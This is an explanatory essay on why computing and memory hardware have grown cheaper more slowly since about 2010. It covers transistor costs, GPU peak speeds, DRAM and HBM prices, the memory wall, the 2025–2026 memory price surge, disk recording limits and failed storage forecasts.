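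Chip makers name each manufacturing generation after a length, such as 28 nanometres, though the newer names no longer match any dimension on the chip. For decades, each generation made transistors smaller and cheaper. A transistor costs as much as processing a wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, divided by the number of working transistors on it. Since the 28-nanometre generation, which reached GPUs in 2012, wafers have needed many more manufacturing steps and become much more expensive. If a new generation fits 1.8 times as many transistors on a wafer that costs 1.8 times as much, each transistor costs the same as before.

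Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies argued in the early 2010s that the cost per transistor would stop falling right after the 28-nanometre generation. Intel replied with charts for investors in which its own cost per transistor was still falling at 14 nanometres. Both may have been right, since Intel ran its own factories and packed its transistors more tightly, while Jones was thinking of firms that buy wafers from others.

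GPU prices cannot settle the dispute, because they are far above the cost of manufacture. A former chip designer compared company accounts in the comments on a forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023). In its financial year to January 2024, Nvidia had $61 billion in revenue and $17 billion in cost of revenue. For AMD, which had less pricing power, the figures were $23 billion and $12 billion. Competition could therefore make AI chips much cheaper without any technical progress, but that drop could happen only once. If transistors really have stopped getting cheaper, lasting gains have to come from better designs and from using fewer bits per number, and the number of bits cannot fall much further.

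### Peak speed and achieved speed

All the GPU estimates in the table use peak speeds from data sheets. A manufacturer calculates the peak by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations that each can do per clock step and by the clock rate. Nvidia's K40, for example, has 15 blocks of 64 units for 64-bit arithmetic. Each unit does two operations per step, at 745 million steps per second:

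15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million = 1.43 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

No real program keeps every unit busy at every step. Units wait for data from memory or other chips, and some parts of a program have too little work for all of them. The clock rate in the formula is often a "boost" rate, which the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos cite estimates that supercomputers typically achieve 5% to 20% of their peak on common scientific work, and that training neural networks achieves 20% to 70%.

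Using peak speeds does not distort the trend if programs achieve a constant share of the peak, and AI Impacts assumed in 2017 that this share was roughly constant. That was reasonable over a short period but is doubtful over a long one, because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the rate at which memory can deliver data. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.3 trillion bytes from memory, so a program has to do about 300 operations on every byte it reads to keep the chip fully busy. This ratio has been rising by 30% a year in Nvidia's best GPUs. Large matrix multiplications can still do enough operations per byte, but many other programs fall further below peak speed with each generation.

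The level of performance also matters for the forecasts. A program that runs at 20% of its hardware's peak performance gets 3.5 times less computation from it than one that runs at 70%, a difference equal to about four and a half years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling time. Purchase prices also exclude the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025).

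### The chart that still rises

One well-known chart of computing per dollar still shows steady growth at the old pace. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson published it in 2021 on his website, steve.blog, as an update of Kurzweil's chart. It runs from a machine used in the American census of 1890 to Tesla's D1, a chip for training neural networks, and shows a 10¹⁹-fold improvement. According to Jurvetson, the computing power $1,000 could buy had doubled every year for the past 35 years, and he advised businesses to plan on another 20 years of the same.

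Jurvetson defends the chart with Kurzweil's argument that each technology eventually slows down, but another takes over. Intel's processors led until about 2010, followed by Nvidia's GPUs and then chips designed only for neural networks. Jurvetson expected circuits that compute with continuous signals to come next. On this view, a study of GPUs alone will inevitably find slower growth, because it covers one maturing technology and leaves out the jumps between technologies. A commenter on a forum post about GPU prices, *How rapidly are GPUs improving in price performance?*, estimated the jump from ordinary processors to GPUs in 2012 at a factor of 50, with more than another factor of ten from specialised chips after 2016.

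This argument has some merit. Someone who trained neural networks on ordinary processors in 2010 and on tensor cores in 2020 got far more than 16 times as much computation per dollar in 2020, and the 2.5-year doubling trend leaves out most of that gain. Kurzweil's 2001 projections already assumed the cheaper calculations of a neural network, so he did not change his criteria afterwards.

The objection is that the unit on the vertical axis changes partway through. The early machines on the chart did exact arithmetic on long numbers and could be used for any calculation, while the latest do rough arithmetic on very short numbers, and only in large blocks. The switch to short numbers is a real gain for neural networks, but the chart shows it as if it were part of a trend that can go on indefinitely. Kurzweil had also estimated that the whole change was worth only about six years of progress.

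Several of Jurvetson's newest points are weak as well. Tesla designed the D1 for its own supercomputer, so there was no market price to plot. Google did not publish the cost of its TPUs or, at the time, the speed of the latest one, so he assumed a speed. When Google later gave him the details, he found that he had slightly overestimated the chip's performance per dollar. He also plotted a chip from Mythic, a company he had invested in.

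Kurzweil's prediction does worse when compared directly with recent hardware. The "super-exponential" post added a 2023 AMD graphics card to the chart and judged it still on the trend. The card performs 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $270, which is 7.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000. The formula that Kurzweil published in 2001 gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for that year, about 140 times as much, or 80 times after adjusting for inflation. The gap looks like ordinary scatter on a chart that covers 19 orders of magnitude and has axis marks a factor of a hundred apart. After adjusting for inflation, it equals about 16 years of progress at a 2.5-year doubling.

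Measuring speed with shorter numbers closes only part of the gap. One commenter pointed out that the post's table labelled some speeds for longer numbers as 8-bit speeds. He gave the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, which cost $1,600, as 661 trillion operations per second, or twice that with sparsity. The higher speed is equivalent to 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, still less than a tenth of the formula's figure before any adjustment for inflation.

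It is less clear from records of the cheapest machines whether growth is still speeding up, as Kurzweil's formula requires. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* used Wikipedia's list of these machines to calculate that the cost of computing fell tenfold about every three years between 1997 and 2015, so computing per dollar doubled about once a year. In the comments on the "super-exponential" post, the former chip designer used the same list and found that successive hundredfold improvements took six years up to 2003, nine years up to 2012 and eleven years up to 2023, which means the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years. Both calculations depend on a handful of machines that volunteers picked, so neither deserves much weight on its own, but the longer record suggests a slowdown.

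On the post's curve, price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023. The post forecast that if the curve held, price-performance would rise about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential trend. In Epoch AI's data, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the beginning of 2023, whereas a doubling every 0.93 years would have made it nearly 8 times. Google's TPU v6e of 2024 offers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but this is weaker support for the curve than it appears, because much of the advantage is Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI prices Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what Nvidia charges its customers.

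## Did computer memory keep getting denser and cheaper?

Since 2010, memory has improved much more slowly than the arithmetic speed of GPUs. Between 1957 and 2018, the price of a gigabyte of working memory (DRAM) fell by an average of 36% a year. From 2010 on it fell by only 12% to 15% a year, and in 2025 and 2026 it rose several-fold. The number of bits per unit of chip area also grew far more slowly than before. Machine intelligence would need memory as well as arithmetic, so cheap GPUs alone are not enough to fulfil a forecast based on hardware.

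### How a DRAM cell works

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor, two layers of metal with an insulator between them, holds an electric charge if the bit is 1 and none if it is 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the bit line, a wire shared by about a thousand cells. Robert Dennard described this design in a 1967 patent application (Woo, Elsasser and Song, 2025, *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*). The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell once every 64 milliseconds, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The D in DRAM stands for "dynamic" and refers to this rewriting.

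To read a cell, the chip switches on the transistor and lets the charge spread onto the bit line, whose voltage then changes by

ΔV = (V_cell − V_line) / (1 + C_line / C_cell),

where V is voltage before the reading and C is capacitance. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *System-Technology Co-Optimization of Bitline Routing and Bonding Pathways in Monolithic 3D DRAM*, give figures for D1b, a recent Samsung generation: about 4 femtofarads (4 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads) for the cell and 20 for the line. At one volt, such a cell holds only about 25,000 electrons. If the cell starts half a volt above the line, the line's voltage rises by 0.5 / (1 + 20/4) = 0.083 volts. The amplifier that detects this change can itself be off by a few hundredths of a volt. With half the capacitance the signal would be 0.045 volts, and the chip would start to misread bits. The smaller charge would also leak away sooner.

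The capacitor therefore cannot shrink along with the rest of the cell. Its capacitance depends on the area of its metal layers. To fit enough area into a small cell, manufacturers etch a deep, narrow hole and line it with metal, insulator and metal again, according to Applied Materials, a maker of chip equipment. The wall of a round hole has an area of π × width × depth, so a hole half as wide must be twice as deep to keep the same area, which quadruples the ratio of depth to width. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) reports that this ratio had been rising exponentially and that engineers expected it to pass 100 in generations below 20 nanometres.

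Such holes are expensive to etch. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason why newer generations have smaller cells but not cheaper ones. Density and price used to improve together, but DRAM can now get denser without getting cheaper.

### Bits per die and per square millimetre

A die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer. The first DRAM dies with 8 gigabits (one gigabyte) appeared in 2014. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) write that quadrupling that capacity to 32 gigabits will take more than ten years. Earlier fourfold gains took three to six years.

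Manufacturers can also raise the capacity of a die by making it larger, but this uses more silicon and does little to lower the price per bit. Density per unit of area excludes gains from larger dies and has grown even less. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that DRAM density doubled every 18 months in its best years, a hundredfold gain per decade, but doubled only once in the decade before the paper.

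ALLPCB, a supplier of circuit boards, disputes that DRAM has stalled, and rightly says that charts with linear axes give that impression. It also argues that the smallest features have halved in size about every seven years for 25 years, but the latest generations have fallen behind that trend. Manufacturers have been making DRAM with features between 10 and 20 nanometres since about 2016, according to All About Circuits, and the first of these generations measured 17 to 19 nanometres. The newest generation in mass production measures about 11.3 nanometres, according to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on memory for AI chips. Halving every seven years would have brought 18 nanometres down to about 6.7 by now.

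The feature size F also gives the area of a cell, which is 6F² in current designs. Shrinking F from 18 to 11.3 nanometres reduced the cell area from 1,944 to 766 square nanometres, a factor of 2.5 in about ten years. This roughly agrees with Patel and his co-authors. Lee and colleagues' comparison implies that D1b holds about 0.43 gigabits per square millimetre, so the figure a decade earlier was probably about 0.2. A hundredfold gain from 0.2 would have given 20 gigabits per square millimetre.

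### What a gigabyte cost

In a study for AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) compared two records of DRAM prices. John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, compiled one for 1957 to 2018, and the market research firm Objective Analysis published the other, for 1991 to 2019. Over the full records, the price per gigabyte fell by 36% a year in McCallum's and by 33% in Objective Analysis's. From 2010 on, it fell more slowly, by 15% and 12% a year. Bergal did not know where Objective Analysis got its data. It may have used McCallum's, so the agreement between the two records is weaker evidence than it would be if they were known to be independent.

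After ten years of falling by a constant share, a dollar buys

After ten years, the same money buys about 87 times as much memory if prices fall 36% a year (1 / 0.64¹⁰), but only about 5 times as much if they fall 15% a year (1 / 0.85¹⁰).

If the old trend had continued from 2010, a dollar would have bought about 17 times as much memory in 2020 as it actually did, or 24 times as much using the 12% figure for the annual price decline. The true shortfall is larger, because the 36% average includes the slow years after 2010 and so somewhat understates the earlier rate.

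DRAM prices also swing widely around their trend. In McCallum's price list, which Ma and Patterson reprint with entries up to April 2025, the cheapest memory cost $3.75 per gigabyte in November 2012, $9.75 in February 2014, $2.81 in June 2016, $7.12 in March 2018 and $1.57 in April 2025. A growth rate for a single decade can therefore depend heavily on its first and last year, and Bergal's version of the list ended in 2018, soon after a peak. Comparing low points avoids this problem, but the price still fell more slowly than the old trend, by only about 7% a year from November 2012 to April 2025. If retail prices are a guide, Dayo and colleagues exaggerate a little when they call the cost per byte flat for over a decade, since the price more than halved in that time.

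Kurzweil's memory forecast required a price of 80 cents per gigabyte by around 2018. The actual price that year was between about $5 and $7, and even in April 2025 it was still twice his figure. (Moravec's machine would need memory at one cent.)

### Stacked memory for AI chips

AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and put a base die with control circuits underneath. The stack sits next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring. Over such short distances, a stack can have far more connections than a memory module on a circuit board, and moving each bit takes less energy. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a stack of the newest type, HBM4, delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, while an ordinary DDR5 module delivers 51. The DDR5 module holds more data, 64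 gigabytes compared with the stack's 48.

Their figures for the largest version of each generation show how HBM has grown:

| Generation | Year | Gigabits per die | Dies per stack | Gigabytes per stack | Gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 16 | 12 | 24 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 16 | 12 | 24 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 24 | 16 | 48 | 1,254 |
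| HBM4 | 2026 | 32 | 16 | 64 | 2,048 |

Capacity per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, but only a factor of four came from denser or larger dies. The other factor of four came from putting more dies in each stack, and every added die costs money. Taller stacks are also harder to make. If each die has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 96% of 4-die stacks will work, but only 85% of 16-die stacks will.

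Ma and Patterson blame such difficulties for the price of HBM. Between 2023 and 2025, that price rose 35%, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. From 2022 to 2025, the price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. The HBM figures come from a bank's 2024 report, so the last part of the rise was probably a projection. HBM also has no public market, so the price series in Stanford's *Memory Prices* relies on analysts' estimates for it.

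Manufacturing difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because a taller stack also spreads the cost of its base die over more memory. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, a stack of 8 dies will cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit in 2027 than a stack of 12. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, so strong demand must have helped keep prices up as well. Epoch AI also found that HBM rose from 52% of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

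### The memory wall

Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second, the memory wall.

| Source | Chips and period | Arithmetic, growth per year | Bandwidth, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Patterson | Nvidia GPUs, 2012–2022, 64-bit | 55% | 33% |
| *Can the Cloud Drive?* | Nvidia A100 to B300, 2020–2025 | 64% | 31% |
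| Micron engineer, 2026 | Processors and HBM in general | 73% | 41% |

The first row converts an 80-fold gain in arithmetic and a 17-fold gain in bandwidth into yearly rates. The second row comes from *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether data centres could steer cars remotely. The third comes from a talk by Raghu Sreeramaneni of the memory maker Micron, quoted by Fireside Alpha, in which he said that every two years arithmetic triples and HBM bandwidth doubles. At the rates in the second row, the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widens tenfold in about ten years.

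Language models suffer from the gap more than most programs. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to use its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each on an Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads 3,350 gigabytes per second. Reading the weights once takes

70 / 3,350 = 0.021 seconds,

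so the model can write at most about 48 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic, two operations per weight, takes only 0.00014 seconds at the chip's 16-bit speed. The processor spends more than 99% of its time waiting, and a processor ten times as fast would write the answer no sooner.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token, so 100 users need hardly more weight traffic than one. But the chip must also store and read intermediate results for each user, and these grow with the length of the conversation. Ma and Patterson point out that models that "think" at length before they answer make this worse. Some companies, including Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid DRAM by filling large chips with SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Language models soon outgrew these chips, and both companies had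 to add DRAM.

The gap between arithmetic and memory is even wider when measured per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs give a 31-fold gain in 16-bit arithmetic per dollar over ten years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 5.6%, so each less than doubled over ten years. FLOP/s per dollar therefore greatly overstates how much cheaper it has become to run a large model for one user, although it is a better guide to the cost of training, which can reuse each weight many times.

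### The price surge of 2025 and 2026

The low memory prices of early 2025 did not last. In October, a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted to order 900,000 wafers in 2029. According to Contrary Research, he gave no monthly figure, and Samsung and SK Hynix together could process about 1.3 million wafers a month in early 2026. Even so, the news pushed up memory prices, which rose faster over the following months.

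The contract prices that large buyers negotiate with manufacturers each quarter rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40% in the third, according to IT之家. For the fourth quarter, the research firm TrendForce forecast a further rise of 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Prices at the end of 2026 would then be nearly three times as high as in the first quarter. In November, TrendForce still expected increases in the first half of 2027 and flat or slightly rising prices after that, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts imply a total increase of between 8% and 31% for 2027.

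TechSpot reported in August 2026 that J.P. Morgan estimated memory prices had risen by more than 400% since the start of 2024. A fivefold rise cancels about ten years of decline at 15% a year. The software researcher Daniel Lemire, whose charts TechSpot describes, put prices back at their 2007 level. This implies a rise much steeper than fivefold, since five times the April 2025 price would be about $8 per gigabyte, a price last recorded in McCallum's list in January 2015.

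The price surge is evidence that demand exceeded production capacity, not that the technology got worse. DRAM cells did not get bigger in 2026, and the same kind of module had cost $1.57 per gigabyte the year before. Manufacturers were moving their most advanced production lines to server memory, and 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that shortages of components and of packaging and testing capacity kept them from filling all their customers' orders. HBM also uses more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM. *Why AI Is Making Your RAM More Expensive*, a blog post by adlrocha, puts the difference at a factor of three to four. If that rough figure is right, each gigabyte of HBM displaces several gigabytes of memory for PCs and phones.

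Sellers had little reason to hold prices down. Decades of price wars had bankrupted most DRAM makers, as SemiAnalysis describes. In the third quarter of 2026, three companies took 87% of the industry's revenue of $192.6 billion, which was up 24.5% from the previous quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Cloud companies paid because they needed the memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that DRAM and flash would take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total capital spending would grow by half in 2027. If these forecasts are right, their capital spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9% in 2027.

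Slow technical progress probably makes such a shortage last longer. When density doubled every 18 months, a manufacturer could double its output by upgrading the machines in an existing factory. Now that density doubles once a decade, most extra supply has to come from new factories, which take years to build. The chief executive of SK Hynix expected demand to exceed supply until after 2030, though he was not a neutral judge because his company sells memory. Earlier surges ended much sooner. After the peak of early 2014, the price fell by 70% in little more than two years. The price in the next glut will be better evidence about the long-run trend than any price from 2026.

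### Could memory catch up?

Developers can make models smaller instead of waiting for cheaper memory. A weight usually takes 16 bits in training but can often be cut to 4 bits when the model runs, so the 70-billion-weight model needs 35 gigabytes instead of 140. This lowers the cost of memory for the weights as much as eight and a half years of price declines at 15% a year, and reading the weights takes a quarter of the time. But, as with arithmetic speed, this method can't go much further because there are few bits left to remove.

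Bandwidth is also still rising. HBM4 has twice as many connections as HBM3E, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expects further gains from placing processors in or near the memory, so that less data has to travel. By Epoch AI's count, the total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, but this came mostly from buying more chips. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) cites industry plans in which HBM stacks stop growing at about 20 dies because of cost and the difficulty of packaging. Ma and Patterson propose stacks of flash memory with about ten times the capacity of HBM. Flash wears out when rewritten often, but it could hold a finished model's weights, which rarely change.

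Pessimists have also been wrong about DRAM before. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *1xnm DRAM Challenges*, most engineers once believed that it would stop shrinking at about 20 nanometres, and manufacturers then hoped to reach the mid-teens. They have since gone below 12. In April 2026, The Component Club's *Samsung Breaks the 10nm DRAM Barrier* reported that Samsung had made a working die below 10 nanometres, though it was not yet ready for production. The die uses a 4F² cell layout instead of 6F², which fits one and a half times as many cells on a chip at the same feature size. Moravec's argument from history predicts this kind of success, but the earlier successes did not bring back the old rate of price decline.

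The largest gain would come from three-dimensional DRAM, which lays the capacitors on their sides and stacks many layers of cells. A cell could then be long without being tall, and manufacturers could add bits by adding layers. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such a chip reached 2.6 gigabits per square millimetre, about six times the density of D1b, and used 60% less energy to read and write. It needed 87 or 137 layers, depending on the transistor material, while the prototypes that Lee and colleagues list have between three and eight. A sixfold gain would equal about 26 years of progress at the recent pace of one doubling per decade, but less than four years at the pace of DRAM's fastest period. Dayo and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what the chips would cost to make. If each added layer costs as much as its bits are worth, memory will get denser without getting cheaper.

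## What happened to disks, flash and tape?

Storage kept getting cheaper after 2010, by about 13% a year for disks and 17% for flash, close to the rate for DRAM before its prices surged. Disks had previously fallen in price per byte much faster, by 30% to 40% a year for three decades, mainly because manufacturers kept fitting more bits on each square inch. This rise in density became known as Kryder's law after the 2005 Scientific American article *Kryder's Law*, about Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. By then, density had risen 50-million-fold since the first disk drive in 1956.

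### Why disk density reached a limit

A hard disk drive contains a stack of spinning platters with a thin magnetic coating. The coating consists of tiny crystals called grains, each magnetised in one of two directions. To write a bit, a head flying a few nanometres above the surface applies a magnetic field that magnetises all the grains in a small patch in the same direction. A sensor in the head later reads the bit by detecting the patch's magnetic field. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017), a talk from IBM, gives the size of a bit as 58 by 11 nanometres. A patch that small contains only about ten grains.

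Engineers can raise density by using fewer grains per bit, but the signal then gets noisier, because the grains are irregular and their differences no longer average out. With half as many grains, the ratio of signal to noise (in power) roughly halves. Engineers can instead make the grains smaller, but heat then flips them more easily. The average time before a grain flips by itself is roughly

t = 10⁻⁹ seconds × exp(KV / kT),

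where V is the grain's volume, K the energy per unit of volume needed to reverse it, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A typical design has KV/kT = 60, which gives more than three billion years. Grains that are a fifth narrower but just as tall have 0.64 times the volume. The exponent then falls to 38, and the average grain flips after about a year and a half.

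A magnetically firmer material, with a higher K, would make the small grains stable again. But writing to it takes a stronger field, and the metals available for the head limit how strong that field can be. Khan (2025), in a talk to storage developers, calls this conflict between noise, stability and ease of writing the "media trilemma". Seagate and its rivals eased this conflict in the mid-2000s by making the magnetisation point into or out of the platter instead of along it. This method, called perpendicular recording, allows stronger writing fields, but it reached its limit at a little over one terabit (a trillion bits) per square inch.

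### Heat-assisted recording

Heat-assisted magnetic recording, or HAMR, briefly heats a material that resists changes to its magnetization, so that it becomes easy to write. A laser in the head heats a tiny spot, the head sets the magnetic direction of the grains, and the spot cools within about a nanosecond, which fixes them in place. This lets manufacturers use smaller grains without losing stability. It is difficult to heat a spot far narrower than the wavelength of light by several hundred degrees, repeatedly for years, without ruining the head just above it. According to Tom's Hardware, Seagate had to replace the heads, the magnetic layer and the platters, which are now glass.

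Seagate was already working on HAMR in 2005. In a 2008 roadmap reproduced by DSHR's Blog (2016), Seagate planned for HAMR to replace perpendicular recording in 2009 and for another method to replace HAMR in 2013. A later Seagate technology chief expected products in 2018, according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Why Hard Drives Are Here to Stay (For Now)*. Seagate shipped HAMR drives in quantity from early 2025, after more than 25 years of work, according to DSHR's Blog's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026). By March 2026, it had begun to ship 40-terabyte drives.

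Moravec had argued that chips would keep improving because research laboratories already had solutions to the next obstacles. HAMR was such a solution for disks, but having it in the laboratory was little help in predicting when it would work. It eventually did, about 16 years later than its developer had planned.

### Density, and capacity from extra platters

The IBM group behind Fontana's talk has kept a yearly record of disks, flash and tape since 2008. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) continues it to 2025. Density refers to the densest product on sale, and price is the industry's revenue divided by the bytes it shipped. The disk figures for 2003, 2005 and 2021 come from Khan, Scientific American and Tom's Hardware.

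| Year | Disk, gigabits per square inch | Disk, $ per terabyte | Flash, gigabits per square inch | Flash, $ per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60 | | | |
| 2005 | 110 | | | |
| 2008 | 380 | 272 | 200 | 3,330 |
| 2009 | 530 | 170 | 280 | 2,230 |
| 2010 | 635 | 100 | 330 | 1,770 |
| 2011 | 750 | 100 | 550 | 1,160 |
| 2012 | 750 | 100 | 550 | 780 |
| 2014 | 900 | 61 | 1,200 | 515 |
| 2016 | 1,100 | 39 | 2,000 | 320 |
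| 2021 | 1,100–1,200 | | | |
| 2025 | 2,130 | 15 | 18,600 | about 70 |

Disk density grew by about 40% a year from 2003 to 2010 and by 8% a year from 2010 to 2025, so its doubling time lengthened from two years to more than eight. (IBM's chart also labels growth as 11% a year, which matches the average since 2008.) If density had kept growing at the 39% a year that Fontana and his co-authors give for 2003 to 2011, it would have reached about 75,000 gigabits per square inch in 2025, 35 times the actual figure. Density barely changed between 2016 and 2021, then rose about 17% a year as HAMR arrived.

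Drive capacity grew faster than density. According to Fontana and colleagues, manufacturers raised capacity from 4 to 10 terabytes largely by putting seven or eight platters in a drive instead of four. Tom's Hardware reports that capacity doubled from 10 to 20 terabytes between 2016 and 2021, while density stayed near 1.1 terabits per square inch and the number of platters rose from seven to nine or ten. The extra platters account for a factor of at most 1.4, so each platter must also have held more. The densest disks of 2016 were probably in smaller drives, with the largest drives reaching that density later.

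Manufacturers also filled drives with helium, which causes less turbulence than air and so lets platters sit closer together. From 2013 they sold "shingled" drives, which hold more because their tracks overlap like roof tiles. To change one track, though, a drive may have to rewrite its neighbours. These gains can't continue for long, because a standard drive is only an inch high and every platter needs its own coating and heads. In early 2017, an 8-terabyte Seagate drive cost 3.8 cents per gigabyte at retail, while a 4-terabyte drive cost 2.5 cents.

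### Extrapolations that failed

In 2002, the science writer Brian Hayes noticed that his disks had doubled in capacity every year since 1997, from 3 to 120 gigabytes. He calculated that at that rate a drive would hold a thousand times more, 120 terabytes, by about 2012. He revisited this projection in *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* (2016). Four more doublings should have produced a petabyte drive (a thousand terabytes) by then, but the largest drives in shops held 10 terabytes and most held 2 to 6.

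Hayes thought the surge of the 1990s needed explaining, rather than the later slowdown. More sensitive read heads and then perpendicular recording had each boosted density, and nothing comparable had followed. The annual doubling he started from was indeed well above the long-run rate. But density growth since 2010 has been slow even compared with that long-run rate, which the Computer History Museum puts at 41% a year from 1957 to 2015.

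Hayes then made a more careful and more modest forecast from 50 years of data, in which density had grown tenfold about every seven years. At that rate, a petabyte drive would arrive around 2031, though he attached "big error bars" to the estimate. The same rate implies a drive of about 270 terabytes in 2026, which is still nearly seven times the capacity of Seagate's new drive.

Kryder's own forecast did no better. In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) assumed that density would keep growing by about 40% a year. Their abstract forecasts that a drive with two 2.5-inch platters would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40 in 2020. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gives the same price but a capacity of "more than 14 TB". The lower of these conflicting figures is what a 500-gigabyte drive, a common size in 2009, would reach after ten years of 40%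 growth. Both were far too high. Even in 2024, the largest 2.5-inch drives held about one terabyte per platter, or two terabytes on two platters. The forecast also implied a price of between $1 and $3 per terabyte, but disks cost about $27 per terabyte in 2020.

Kryder and Kim mainly asked whether any of 13 new kinds of memory could displace disks by 2020, and they correctly predicted that disks would probably remain cheapest. But they were also wrong about flash, which they expected to stop improving before 2020. Its density has instead grown by about 30% a year. Both errors led them to exaggerate the advantage of disks. Disks still stayed cheaper, because flash cost roughly ten times as much per gigabyte in 2009 and closed only part of the gap.

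Manufacturers' roadmaps were wrong in the same way, even those made after the slowdown had begun. In 2014, an industry consortium projected growth of 30% a year, with 10 terabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives by 2025, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by '25* (2014). The roadmap that Khan showed in 2025 doesn't reach 10 terabits per square inch until 2040. It projects more than 4 terabits by 2028, which would take growth of 23% a year. Growth then slows to about 6% a year by the late 2030s.

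### The floods in Thailand

David Rosenthal, a specialist in long-term digital storage who writes DSHR's Blog, and Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, plotted disk prices up to 2014 and found that prices had begun to fall more slowly in 2010. Rosenthal therefore doesn't blame the end of Kryder's law on the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make disks and made prices jump.

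Rosenthal was right that the slowdown began before the floods. Density grew 39% in 2009, 20% in 2010 and 18% in 2011. It is better evidence than price because damage to factories doesn't make a design less dense. IBM's yearly prices can't show when the slowdown began, because the price per terabyte still fell 41% in 2010 and the 2011 average includes the months after the floods. The floods may have contributed to the standstill of 2012.

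Weaker demand is another possible cause. Hayes pointed out that people who stream films and keep files in the cloud need less space at home, and yearly shipments fell from 652 million drives in 2010 to 425 million in 2016. But cloud companies needed more and more capacity, and manufacturers paid for extra platters to supply it. They probably wouldn't have done this if they could have made the bits smaller cheaply.

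According to Rosenthal, disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have cost on the old trend. He projected that by 2020 it would cost 130 to 300 times the trend price. Those multiples are right only if prices on the old trend fell by about half each year, which is faster than the 30% to 40% he gives for the previous three decades. If prices had fallen 40% a year from IBM's 2010 figure, a terabyte would have cost $0.60 in 2020. It actually cost $27, still 45 times as much.

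The records of a single large buyer show the same break. The backup company Backblaze paid about $0.06 per gigabyte in early 2011 and $0.028 in early 2017, a fall of 12% a year. If prices had kept falling 40% a year, it would have paid

0.06 × 0.6⁶ = $0.0028,

a tenth as much. In 2017 Backblaze concluded that prices could hardly go lower. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* withdrew this five years later, when the company was paying $0.0144, and forecast one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025. IBM's average for 2025 was still 1.5 cents, and in 2026 disk prices rose steeply along with those of other memory.

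### Flash: from smaller cells to taller stacks

Flash memory stores a bit as electric charge, as DRAM does, but it traps the charge behind an insulator inside a transistor, where the charge stays for years without power. The charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, and the chip reads the bit by testing that voltage. Each transistor, or cell, can hold several bits if the chip can distinguish enough levels of charge. Storing n bits takes 2ⁿ levels, so three bits need 8 and four bits need 16.

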